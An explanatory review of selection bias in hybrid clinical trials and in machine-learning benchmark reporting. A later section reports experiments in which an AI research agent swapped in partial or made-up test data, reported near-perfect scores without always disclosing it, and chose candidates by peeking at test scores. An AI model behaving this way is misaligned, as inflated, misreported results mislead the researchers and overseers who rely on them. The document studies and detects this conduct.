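Borrowing from all the historical trials raised power from 39% to 53% and kept the type I error rate within simulation noise of its 2.5% target. Dropping one trial at random changed almost nothing, but dropping the one with the highest response rate raised the error rate to 3.48%. Both rules keep seven trials, so the difference comes from using the results to choose which trial to drop.

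Optimal power selection more than doubled the error rate, to 6.18%. This is about half the 12.5% calculated earlier for a developer who compares one new score with the lowest of eight, partly because the concurrent controls move the estimate closer to the true value.

Some of the bias comes from vague priors rather than selection. In the separate analysis, these priors pull both response rates toward 50%, and the control rate moves further because it is lower, which produces a bias of −1.17 points. For example, if exactly 20% of 30 controls and 40% of 30 treated patients respond, the analysis estimates rates of 21.9% and 40.6%, a difference of 18.8 points instead of 20. The small bias with full selection probably has a similar cause, because the treatment group still has a vague prior. Choosing for power added 2.6 points to the bias compared with full selection.

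Selection also removed most of the accuracy gained from borrowing. The typical error was 11.02 points with optimal power selection and 11.09 without any historical data. Threshold selection even achieved slightly higher power than optimal power selection. A likely reason is that Chiam and colleagues saved computing time by choosing the subsets with a simpler prior than the one they used in the final analysis.

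Threshold and optimal power selection also produced a bias of about 2 to 3 points with test-then-pool when the new trial had 60 patients. The error rate exceeded 2.5% even with full selection, unless heterogeneity was low.

### What makes the effect larger

At every level of heterogeneity, selection raised the error rate much more when there were many small historical trials (eight of 30 patients each) than when there were fewer, larger ones (four of 90 each). Eight trials offer 255 subsets to choose from, while four offer 15. The results of the smaller trials also vary more by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 4.

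Greater heterogeneity also increased the effect, because more extreme trials were available for selection. At the highest level of heterogeneity, however, the error rate exceeded its target even with full selection. With low heterogeneity and 90 patients per historical trial, selection did not increase power, since nearly all the trials already predicted the new control rate well.

Selection also has more influence when the concurrent control group is small. Hybrid trials often assign two or three patients to treatment for each one assigned to control. With 60 patients and a 3:1 ratio, only 15 are concurrent controls. The outcome-dependent rules raised the error rate more at these ratios.

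In one variant of optimal power selection, Chiam and colleagues allowed investigators to drop a trial only if they also dropped every earlier one. This left nine possible selections from eight trials, including none. The restriction reduced the error rate from 6.18% to 3.63% and the bias from 2.98 to 0.43 points. But power was 48%, so using all eight trials would have been better on every measure.

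### Time trends and larger trials

In one scenario, control response rates rose over time, from about 14% in the earliest historical trial to about 20% in the new one. Another kept the original historical trials but enlarged the new trial to 500 patients and reduced the true effect to 6.35 points, so that the new trial alone still had about 39% power.

| Selection rule | Time trend: type I error rate | Time trend: bias | Large trial: type I error rate | Large trial: bias |
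|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate analysis | 2.20% | −1.17 | 2.57% | −0.04 |
| Full | 3.95% | 1.85 | 2.83% | 0.18 |
| Drop-the-best | 5.27% | 2.62 | 3.28% | 0.41 |
| Threshold | 6.54% | 3.38 | 4.29% | 0.80 |
| Optimal power | 7.33% | 3.47 | 4.35% | 0.79 |

With the time trend, even full selection raised the error rate to 3.95%, because earlier patients really did respond less often. Optimal power selection added 3.4 points, about as much as it had without a trend. The effects of the trend and selection on false positives are therefore roughly additive. Their effects on bias overlap more, since selection added only 1.6 points to the bias the trend had already caused.

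In the large trial, optimal power selection produced a smaller bias, but the true effect was also smaller. The bias was about 12% of the true effect, compared with about 15% in the main case, so the relative exaggeration hardly changed.

### The secukinumab trial

The case study uses real data. In the secukinumab trial introduced earlier, 14 of 24 patients on the drug and 1 of 6 on placebo had responded after six weeks. Only three of the placebo patients reached the six-week assessment, and the analysis counted the others as non-responders. Chiam and colleagues applied their rules to the eight earlier placebo groups. They used a threshold of 25% because the trial's designers had expected that response rate on placebo.

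| Selection rule | Historical trials used | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Probability that the drug is better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate analysis | 0 | 0.327 | −0.047 to 0.624 | 0.959 |
| Full | 8 | 0.335 | 0.090 to 0.561 | 0.994 |
| Drop-the-best | 7 | 0.348 | 0.110 to 0.566 | 0.996 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.387 | 0.123 to 0.611 | 0.995 |
| Optimal power | 1 | 0.444 | 0.223 to 0.640 | 0.998 |

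On its own, the trial narrowly missed the required probability of 0.975. With all eight historical trials it passed easily, and the estimated effect barely changed. With the single trial chosen for power, the estimated effect rose by 11 percentage points. The estimated response rate on the drug is 57.7% throughout, so the whole increase comes from the placebo estimate, which is about 24% with all eight trials and about 13% with the chosen one.

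Discarding seven of the eight historical trials made the result look more precise as well as larger. When all eight are used, the analysis allows for differences between trials, which widens the interval. A single trial leaves no differences to estimate, so the analysis counts its patients almost as if they had belonged to the new trial, and the interval is narrower.

The drug also passed with all eight trials, so selection didn't change the verdict here. The true effect is unknown. The raw difference within the trial was 41.7 points, which is closer to the estimate from the selected trials than to the estimate from all eight, but it is weak evidence because the trial had only six placebo patients.

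Investigators would have been considerably tempted to select at the planning stage. The calculated probability of success was 19% without historical data, 44% with all eight trials and 62% with the chosen one. The 62% is partly circular because it averages over the placebo rates that investigators consider plausible, and they would have taken those rates from the trial they had picked for its low result.

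Chiam and colleagues also calculated error rates for this fixed set of historical trials. When the new placebo rate matched the historical average, the error rate stayed below 2.5% with full and random selection but exceeded 2.5% with threshold and optimal power selection. Selection added only 1 to 6 points of power. Some of the excess error remained even in a hypothetical trial of 3,000 patients.

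### Can down-weighting correct for selection?

Both analyses in the simulation already discount historical data that conflict with the new data, and this helps limit the harm from selecting trials. When the new control rate was much higher than the historical one, investigators who had selected low-scoring trials stopped borrowing sooner than those who had used all the historical trials. Once the gap between the two rates was large enough, their results were no worse than those of investigators who had used every trial.

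But moderate selection produces gaps too small to notice. Suppose the true control rate is 20%, and the selected historical data are worth 40 patients with a response rate of 15%. If 6 of 30 concurrent controls respond, the robust prior's vague part has a weight of only about 3%. The estimated control rate is 17.3%, almost the same as the 17.1% from pooling the 70 patients. More than half of the historical data's 5-point error remains, and almost all of the reduction comes from averaging with the concurrent patients.

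Selection can increase the weight of the historical data. In the main case, seven historical trials carried as much weight as 36 concurrent patients after a random exclusion, and as much as 45 after investigators removed the trial with the highest result. The remaining trials agree more closely without it, and under the model, closer agreement implies that they predict the new trial better. With high heterogeneity and eight trials of 90 patients, threshold selection raised the weight from 28 patients to 63, even though it discarded some of the data.

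Test-then-pool has a similar weakness. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) reports criticism that the method cannot detect bias consistently. *On the Two-Step Hybrid Design for Augmenting Randomized Trials Using Real-World Data* found that an existing design of this kind exceeded its intended type I error rate even with exchangeable controls. Four corrected versions kept to the intended rate in that case, but none did when the controls were not exchangeable. Selection destroys exchangeability, so these corrections would not work for selected controls.

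More fundamentally, discounting cannot restore the trials that investigators left out. The randomized patients provide an independent check. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externally Controlled Trials* that analyzing these patients alone remains valid, though it is often underpowered. The secukinumab trial had six placebo patients for this check.

### Is type I error the wrong yardstick?

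Another objection is that type I error at fixed true values may be a poor measure of a Bayesian analysis with an informative prior. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) raised this in reply to *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a way to decide how much additional type I error to accept when borrowing, based on how far the old and new data disagree.

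They object in particular to calculations that fix both the true control rate and the historical result. If the historical and concurrent controls share one true average, both results should vary around it. Holding the historical result constant, however far it lies from that average, amounts to assuming that the model is wrong. In the example they discuss, the two observed averages would rarely differ by more than 0.77, a gap close to the expected treatment effect. They add that a Bayesian analysis is calibrated by construction when averaged over the prior, and that investigators who doubt its assumptions should change the model of the data rather than the decision threshold.

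This criticism applies to the error rates in the secukinumab case, which use a fixed historical dataset. It is weaker against the main simulation, where the historical results vary from run to run along with the new ones. In that simulation, full selection came close to the target error rate, and the increase in the error rate came from selection.

The guarantee of calibration also depends on a correct likelihood, the formula that gives the probability of the data for each possible response rate. Chiam and colleagues point out that selection changes this formula. Suppose 5 of 30 control patients responded in a historical trial. The ordinary binomial formula gives this result a probability of 17.2% if the true rate is 20% and 4.6% if it is 30%, so the trial is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. Now suppose readers see only trials with at most 6 responders. A trial has a 60.7% chance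 of passing that filter if the true rate is 20%, but only a 15.9% chance if it is 30%. Among the trials that pass, 5 responders has a probability of 28.4% at the lower rate and 29.1% at the higher, so the result provides almost no evidence for either rate.

A Bayesian analyst must model how the trials were selected unless the data from all eight are available. The usual robust prior does not model this selection. Friede and Röver do not discuss selection, but their advice to put departures from the assumptions into the likelihood would also require modeling it.

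### Selection, ordinary conflict and the price of power

Old and new controls can differ even without selection. Zhu and colleagues distinguish measured differences between the patients, such as tumor size, from differences in outcome that remain between otherwise comparable patients. Neither occurs on average in the main simulation, so selection alone causes the rise from 2.63% to 6.18%.

Ordinary conflict also limits how much power investigators can gain from borrowing, even with an honestly chosen set of trials. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in many standard settings, borrowing from a fixed external dataset cannot increase power under strict control of the type I error rate. Once the external data are fixed, only the new data can vary, so any borrowing method amounts to a rule for which new results count as a success. In these settings, statisticians already know the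 most powerful rule for a given error rate, and no borrowing method can beat it, including those that adapt to conflict.

In the pediatric trial, for example, the investigators want to show that more than 20% of children respond, with a type I error rate of at most 5%. Without the adult data, they need 13 responders among 40 children. Borrowing from the adults lowers this to 12 with a robust prior and 11 with test-then-pool. That increases power, but requiring only 12 responders also raises the type I error rate from 4.3% to 8.8%. If the investigators tighten either method until the error rate is back below 5%, they need 13 responders again.

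The main simulation is an exception to this, since full selection raised power by 14 points with almost no increase in false positives. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues explain that borrowing can increase power while keeping the error rate under control if the external data are also random and come from the same distribution as the new data. The main simulation averages over such data. When Chiam and colleagues instead tightened the thresholds to limit the error rate over a range of new control rates, borrowing generally gave less power than the separate analysis. So the gain depends on the old and new controls being exchangeable, and selection undermines that.

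Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, therefore recommend comparing borrowing with an ordinary test at the same type I error rate. A rough normal approximation allows this comparison for the main case. At full selection's error rate of 2.63%, a separate analysis would have about 42% power, so full selection's 53% is a substantial gain. At optimal power selection's error rate of 6.18%, a separate analysis would have about 58% power, and optimal power selection achieved 60%. Relaxing the error rate, without using any historical patients, could thus have produced most of optimal power selection's advantage over full selection.

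The 2023 paper also shows that a trial's type I error rate can depend heavily on which external dataset it borrows from. In one example, a trial with a single treatment group borrowed at half weight from each of 100 simulated datasets in turn, all from a treatment with no effect. The trial's type I error rate averaged 1.9%, but ranged from 0.03% to 11.5% depending on the dataset. Investigators who use whatever dataset exists get a low or high error rate by luck. If they can choose among several after seeing the results, they can pick one with a high error rate, whether or not they realize it.

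### Limits of the simulation

Chiam and colleagues chose hypothetical selection rules to show how severe the bias could become. They did not measure how often trial sponsors select historical controls by their results. The optimal power rule is especially demanding because it assumes that investigators know the true response rates and search every subset. Drop-the-best is closer to something an investigator could do without much thought, and it raised the error rate by less than one percentage point in the main case.

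The simulation also covers only binary outcomes (response or no response) and the selection of whole studies, not individual patients. Chiam and colleagues expect similar effects for continuous outcomes and survival times but did not test them. They used only one weight for the vague prior and one kind of prior for heterogeneity. Their version of test-then-pool compares all the historical controls with the concurrent group at once. Testing each historical trial separately might catch more of the extreme ones.

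## Choosing benchmark subsets and rival methods after seeing scores

In the simulated hybrid trials, investigators chose historical controls before they had any results from the new trial. But a developer deciding which benchmarks to report usually knows the scores of both the new model and the baseline, so luck in either can influence the choice. Several research groups have measured how much this could matter. They start with a complete table of results, with a score for every method on every dataset, and calculate how good each method would look if its developer published only part of the table.

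A complete table includes the results that an ordinary paper omits. But the researchers do the selecting themselves, usually by searching for the most flattering subset, so their figures show how much selection could affect the results, not how often anyone does it. *The Benchmark Lottery*, by Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), had already shown that the choice of tasks alone can change which method looks best. As for how often selection happens, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that AI developers optimize for particular benchmarks or report their scores strategically. Experiments with AI agents that choose their own benchmarks, and audits of what laboratories publish, address that question more directly.

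### Ten benchmarks and two equal models

Suppose an old and a new model are equally good on each of ten benchmarks. Their scores differ only by chance, and the difference on each benchmark is independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A typical set of differences, new minus old, would be +3, +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −3, which average zero. If the developer reports only the four most favorable benchmarks, the new model wins all four, by an average of 1.75 points.

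Over many repetitions, the four largest of ten normally distributed differences average 0.89 standard deviations, or 1.8 points here. The new model leads on at least four of the ten benchmarks 83% of the time, so the developer can usually report four benchmarks and show a lead on all of them. With four benchmarks fixed in advance, the new model would lead on all four only 6% of the time. Omitting only the two worst results still creates an average false gain of 0.6 points.

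A one-sided test at the 2.5% level that treats the four benchmarks as the only ones would falsely declare an improvement about 40% of the time, compared with the 12.5% calculated earlier for the lowest of eight baselines. Averaging makes the problem worse because going from the single best benchmark to the best four cuts the lead needed to pass the test from 3.9 points to 2.0, but cuts the false gain only from 3.1 points to 1.8.

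As with a selected baseline, rerunning both models on the four chosen benchmarks would remove the luck but not any real difference. In this example the whole lead is luck, so on average the rerun would show no lead.

### Thirteen forecasting models

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks for predicting future values of a series. The models forecast thirteen benchmark datasets (the paper's table lists fourteen) on subjects such as tourism, employment and road traffic. For each model, Roque and colleagues then searched the results for the subsets of one to six datasets on which it ranked best by percentage error.

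Selecting datasets could make some weak or erratic models look excellent. Informer and TCN, two of the neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A developer could present Informer as the best of the thirteen models by choosing as many as five datasets, and TCN by choosing as many as six. On those subsets, both beat NHITS, a neural network that tied with ETS, a classical method, for the best median rank across all the datasets.

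With three chosen datasets, seven of the thirteen models (54%) could appear best and twelve could appear in the top three. With four, the number Roque and colleagues say most studies report, six models (46%) could appear best and ten (77%) could appear in the top three. With six datasets, ten could still appear in the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of wrongly naming a model the best by about 40%.

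The 46% counts every model that tops at least one set of four, including any that do so on merit, and the favorable set differs from model to model. If all thirteen models had been equally good, chance alone would have let most of them top some set of four, so a figure as low as 46% reflects real differences in quality. Many of the reversals are probably real too, since different methods suit different kinds of series. The paper also calls any small, unrepresentative selection "cherry-picking", even a random one, so its term covers more than selection based on outcomes.

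Most researchers also wouldn't attempt an exhaustive search. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) tried a more realistic procedure in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They took a published comparison of thirteen methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets and varied four choices: which datasets to include, how to measure performance, how to fill in missing results and how to average. This gave 288 combinations. Eight methods ranked first under at least one combination, and four others ranked no higher than second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked no higher than third.

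Nießl and colleagues then made the four choices one at a time, keeping whichever option most improved a given method's rank. This search found the best possible rank for eight of the thirteen methods and came within one place of it for three more. All but two methods needed at most two changes. A researcher who adjusts an analysis until the results look sensible could therefore inflate a method's rank almost as much as one who tries every combination of options. Nießl and colleagues point out that readers cannot check whether this happened, because a paper does not show when its authors made each choice.

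### Deleting the first quarter of every series

The forecasting study involved respectable methods, but Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that selection can also make a pointless method look useful. They maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the training example closest to it in ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

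Dau and colleagues wrote a short fictional report on a "novel" distance called FQT. FQT stands for First Quarter Truncation, and it is the baseline distance calculated after deleting the first 25% of each series. It beat the baseline on all twenty datasets in the report, reducing the error rate by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points. Every number was true and came from the same classifier and the same training/test split.

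FQT won on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and drew or lost on the other 66, where a win meant reducing error by at least one percentage point. The fictional report had included all 19 wins and one smaller improvement. The losses were generally larger than the wins, and accuracy fell by 23 points on a dataset of medical images.

A reader would probably not have been fooled by FQT once the report explained it. Dau and colleagues argue that many more complicated algorithms also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, and that these would be harder to dismiss. They cite published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining why, but do not allege cherry-picking, because an outsider cannot tell whether it happened.

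### How many results a developer would have to omit

Among later studies, Oh (2026), in *Position*, comes closest to repeating the forecasting study, but asks the reverse question. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, Oh calculated the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would erase the better model's lead. Oh used public results up to the end of 2025 from ten leaderboards, comparing up to 20 of the top models on each.

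| Leaderboard | Datasets or subjects | Average share to remove | Pairs that reverse if a fifth or less is removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 39% | 35% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 35% | 36% |
| TabArena, two-class problems (tables of data) | 30 | 21% | 59% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 22% | 57% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 17% | 75% |

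The percentages of Roque and colleagues would probably be too high for language models, because forecasting was the most fragile field. The two forecasting rows use the same models and datasets. Squaring the errors lets a few datasets with very large errors dominate the average, so a developer can change the ranking by omitting them.

On HELM MMLU, the rate of fragile comparisons stayed about the same whether Oh sampled 7 subjects or used all 57. Selection is still harder to hide with more subjects, because removing a fifth of them means omitting 11 of 57 rather than 1 of 7.

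The order of two models is easier to reverse when their scores are very close. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored language models on half of the questions in each of five benchmarks, keeping those on which model families such as Llama and Qwen differed least after allowing for overall ability. The overall rankings barely changed. But among models from different families that were originally within one point of each other, 31% to 47% of pairs changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when random halves of the same four benchmarks were used. On the fifth benchmark, both kinds of subset reversed about a third of pairs. Zheng and Yang did not choose questions to favor any model, but a developer who tried several plausible subsets would have a good chance of finding one that reversed a lead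 of less than a point.

### Leaving out a strong rival

Developers can also choose which rival methods to include. In *When Are Predictions Enough?*, Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026) measured how much this choice matters when combining deepfake detectors, programs that judge whether an image is real or AI-generated. They kept the detectors frozen, without further training, and compared two ways of combining them, using either their final predictions alone or the internal features from which each detector makes its prediction.

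They measured performance by AUROC (called AUC earlier), which here is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen fake image higher than a randomly chosen real one, averaged over images from eight generators.

The effect was largest for a group of six weak detectors. Combining their features scored 0.822. The best of three simple ways of combining their predictions (averaging, logistic regression and a small neural network) scored 0.590, giving features an apparent advantage of 0.232. Adding a fourth method, based on decision trees, raised the best prediction score to 0.762 and reduced the advantage to 0.060. Leaving out that method had inflated the advantage by 0.172, nearly three quarters of the original figure. For six detectors with different architectures, the inflation was 0.074.

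These results do not show outcome-dependent selection of baselines. Pereira and colleagues grouped the rivals by type of method, rather than dropping the tree-based one for scoring well. Within each set, they picked the rival with the best test score, which works against the feature method. They did pick the six weak detectors by their scores on the test images, so the 0.172 comes from a deliberately extreme group. The experiment shows how much the reported advantage depends on the set of baselines. Leaving out the tree-based method would inflate that advantage equally whether a developer removed it after seeing its score or never thought of trying it.

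The size of the effect also depends on repeated images in the data. About two thirds of the test images also appeared in the data used to fit or tune the combined systems. Removing duplicates from the training data, while leaving this overlap in place, reduced the inflation from 0.172 to 0.096 for the weak detectors and from 0.074 to 0.012 for the other group. In a stricter test, Pereira and colleagues trained on seven generators and tested on the eighth, excluding identical images. Restricting the rivals to the three simple methods then inflated the advantage by at most 0.026.

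Small changes can still matter near a significance threshold. In the stricter test on the group with different architectures, expanding the set of rivals from 10 to 22 reduced the feature method's lead only from 0.082 to 0.081, but the p-value rose from 0.047 to 0.055, above the conventional 5% threshold.

Choosing a single rival gives a developer more freedom. For the same group, on the original split of the data, the 20 ways of combining predictions scored between 0.682 and 0.860, while combining features scored 0.966. Depending on which rival they chose, a developer could report an advantage from 0.105 to 0.284. Much of that range reflects real differences between the rivals.

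### When a subset is legitimate

No team can test on every dataset. Dau and colleagues praise one that tested on 17 datasets from the archive and explained that its algorithm was slow and these datasets had relatively few cases. They are less impressed by authors who cite a lack of space, since a single chart can summarize any number of datasets.

A subset can also be chosen to represent the whole benchmark. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. For time-series classification, the resulting subsets preserved the full ranking of models better than random subsets did, provided that the information used to compare datasets was meaningful. A smaller experiment with language tasks gave similar results using structured descriptions of the tasks. These descriptions contain no scores, so a choice based on them cannot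 favor a model because of its results.

Two reasonable evaluation choices sometimes answer different questions. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested a company's existing method for forecasting the value of work sold on its marketplace. Of nineteen methods compared over the same periods, it ranked second at predicting the market total and seventeenth at predicting individual customers' spending. A company that needs only the total has good reason to report only that ranking, but the report becomes selective if the company decides which forecast matters after seeing both rankings.

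Choosing benchmarks by topic works the same way. Suppose the ten benchmarks in the earlier example cover five topics, two per topic. A developer who set out to build a better coding model can report only the two coding benchmarks without bias, as long as the claim is only about coding. But if the developer looks at all the scores and then presents the model as a specialist in whichever topic went best, the model will appear to beat an equally good rival by 1.6 points on average. That false gain is almost as large as the one from freely picking the four best benchmarks, even though the published selection follows a sensible rule.

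## Experiments with AI systems that choose their own benchmarks and results

AI systems that do research on their own make it easier to test whether selection happens, because experimenters can run the same system hundreds of times, change only the scores it sees, and check whether its choices change. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) did this with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan a study, write and run the code, and write the paper.

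### Choosing four benchmarks out of twenty

A research system might choose a benchmark because it is popular, or do well on it because the answers were in its training data. Luo and colleagues invented a task to rule out both. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row based on several conditions, such as whether it contains exactly three triangles or has a red symbol in fourth place. The research system has to develop a model that learns from examples to predict which rows the rule accepts.

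Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave each a random five-letter name and shuffled their order in every run. They asked the systems to pick four. In one condition, the prompt listed an invented "state-of-the-art" score for each benchmark, with higher scores for easier benchmarks. In the other, it listed no scores, so the systems had no information about difficulty.

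The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research proposals in each condition. The table covers only those that named benchmarks: 308 in the condition without scores and 350 in the condition with scores.

| Difficulty of chosen benchmarks | Reference scores shown | Reference scores hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easiest | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
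| Hardest | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The scores clearly influenced the system's choice, but it favored benchmarks with high reference scores, which leave less room for improvement than a weak baseline would. If those scores had contained noise, this preference would have made its algorithm's gain look smaller, as happens with any baseline picked for its high score. The preference is therefore more likely to inflate the accuracy a paper reports than the gain it claims. The system also chose before running any experiments, so it could not select benchmarks based on its own results. The prompt's instruction to explain how the benchmarks suited the algorithm's strengths may have encouraged the preference.

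Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty. It did so in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% when the prompt contained no scores. This is a poor way to choose benchmarks, but it does not favor the new system because the list order was random.

Both systems sometimes replaced the benchmark. In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the benchmark or made up its own data. In four of those five runs, it reported scores between 97% and 100%. The finished papers did not always disclose the change. A reader who compared a score of 100% with the 70% reference score would see a 30-point gain that came from changing the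 test.

### Swapping the test scores

Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an automatic scoring step, called the reward function, to decide which to pursue or report. In good practice, researchers make this choice using training and validation data and keep the test data for a final measurement. Luo and colleagues found that the reward functions also had access to the test scores, and tested whether those scores affected the choice.

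The experiment used 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. An altered version of each project reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score and the worst candidate had the best. Each system chose ten times from every original set and ten times from every altered one.

| Rank on training and validation data | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
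|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less strongly. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. The 200 choices in each condition come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, but the shift is too large for this to matter much.

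The AI Scientist v2 did best-of-N selection on the test scores. In the reversed sets, it chose the worst candidate even though that candidate did badly in validation and well on the test. A careful researcher might also hesitate over the opposite gap, but the two gaps were equally suspicious, so this kind of caution doesn't explain the system's choices.

Luo and colleagues did not measure how much this inflates a reported score. The effect could be modest on a large test. With 10,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, random variation in which items are chosen gives a score a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the highest score among five equally good candidates would be at most about 0.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 items, it would be up to 1.5 points too high.

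### Detecting selection from logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether one can detect such choices from logs and code. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of problem, including poor benchmark choice and selection on test results, in research by the two systems. For each problem, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the problem. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

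The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. It caught 67% of the projects that selected on test results, up from 32%, because the logs contain experiments that the paper omits. The logs therefore give the auditor nearly the whole candidate pool, which the statistical corrections for selection also require.

Even with all the material, the model wrongly flagged 27% of the projects that had not selected on test results, and 42% of those with no problem in their choice of benchmarks. If one project in ten selected on test results, the model would correctly flag 67 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 243, so only about 22% of its warnings would be right. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the problems by hand, particularly training on test data and misuse of metrics, and these may be easier to find than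 problems that arise naturally. Newer models would probably be better auditors, but they could still find only problems that show up in the logs.

### False promotions in a self-improving system

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to a program and keeps those that score better. The current version, called the incumbent, is the baseline that each new candidate must beat. Sun and colleagues measured how often such a loop makes a "false promotion", replacing the incumbent with a version that is no better.

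Sun and colleagues had a small language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from data such as elevation and soil. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates a round, and reused the same 2,000 or 10,000 test items throughout. They estimated the true gain on a separate set of 50,000 items that the runs never used. They ran each method with 30 seeds at both test sizes.

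The simplest method promoted the best-scoring candidate in each round if it beat the incumbent by any margin. The table compares this method with three stricter ones, including Sun and colleagues' own, REUSE. True gain is the average improvement of the final program over the starting one, in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 items | True gain, 2,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items | True gain, 10,000 items |
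|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best candidate each round | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% significance test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 possible tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 test items, nearly a fifth of the simplest method's promotions were false. Using 10,000 items barely reduced the number of false promotions, probably because the method accepts any lead, however small, and an equally good candidate is about as likely to be slightly ahead as slightly behind on a test of any size. The larger test did limit the damage from the worst promotion, which lowered the program's accuracy by 0.61 points, compared with 0.89 points on the smaller test.

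The counts are approximate because the 50,000 items also leave some uncertainty. If two versions disagree on 5% of items, the standard error of their score difference is about 0.1 points, so some promotions with a true effect near zero may be misclassified.

### Three ways a false promotion can arise

The first is selection within a round. If eight candidates and the incumbent are equally good and their scores equally noisy, each of the nine is equally likely to score highest. Ignoring ties, the chance that at least one candidate beats the incumbent in the first round is therefore 8 in 9.

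Repeated testing is a separate problem. If the loop tested one candidate per round, on fresh data at the 5% level, 200 candidates with no real advantage would still produce about ten false promotions.

Adaptive dependence comes from adaptive reuse, described earlier. If a change helps only on these 2,000 items by chance, proposals that build on it will be partly fitted to the same items before anyone compares them. Ordinary corrections for the number of tests don't account for this, because they assume that each candidate is independent of the data used to test it.

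The experiment provides little evidence that adaptive dependence caused many of the false promotions. Testing each candidate at the 5% level removed nearly all of them, although this rule corrects for none of the three problems across the whole run. Dividing the 5% among all possible tests removed the rest, although this does not correct for adaptive dependence either. Most of the false promotions therefore seem to have come from accepting tiny leads. A more capable system, or one given more detailed feedback, might fit itself to the test items better.

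### How REUSE divides its error budget

REUSE hides the test scores from the system that proposes changes. That system learns only whether REUSE promoted a candidate and, if so, which one, so information about the test items reaches it only through the sequence of decisions. It can freely use the training data and a separate development set.

The number of possible sequences is limited. If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$, with $K$ candidates a round, the promotions can have occurred in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. For any one of these sequences, the next candidates would be the same whatever the test items were, so an ordinary significance test is valid. REUSE therefore divides the total error rate $\alpha$ among all the comparisons that could arise. Each comparison receives

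$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The terms $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ divide the error budget among rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds $\alpha$. In the experiment, REUSE used half of each share for the promotion test and half for calculating a lower bound on the true gain. The promotion test uses only the items where the candidate and the incumbent differ, and checks whether the candidate wins more of them than expected by chance. With $\alpha=5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

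The required evidence grows quickly. With eight candidates a round, each comparison in the first round has an error budget of about 0.16%. By the tenth round, after three promotions, it has less than one ten-billionth. If the two versions disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, the smallest reliably detectable improvement is 2.7 points in the first round and 4.9 points in the tenth, according to an approximate formula from Sun and colleagues. With 10,000 items, these fall to 1.2 and 2.2 points.

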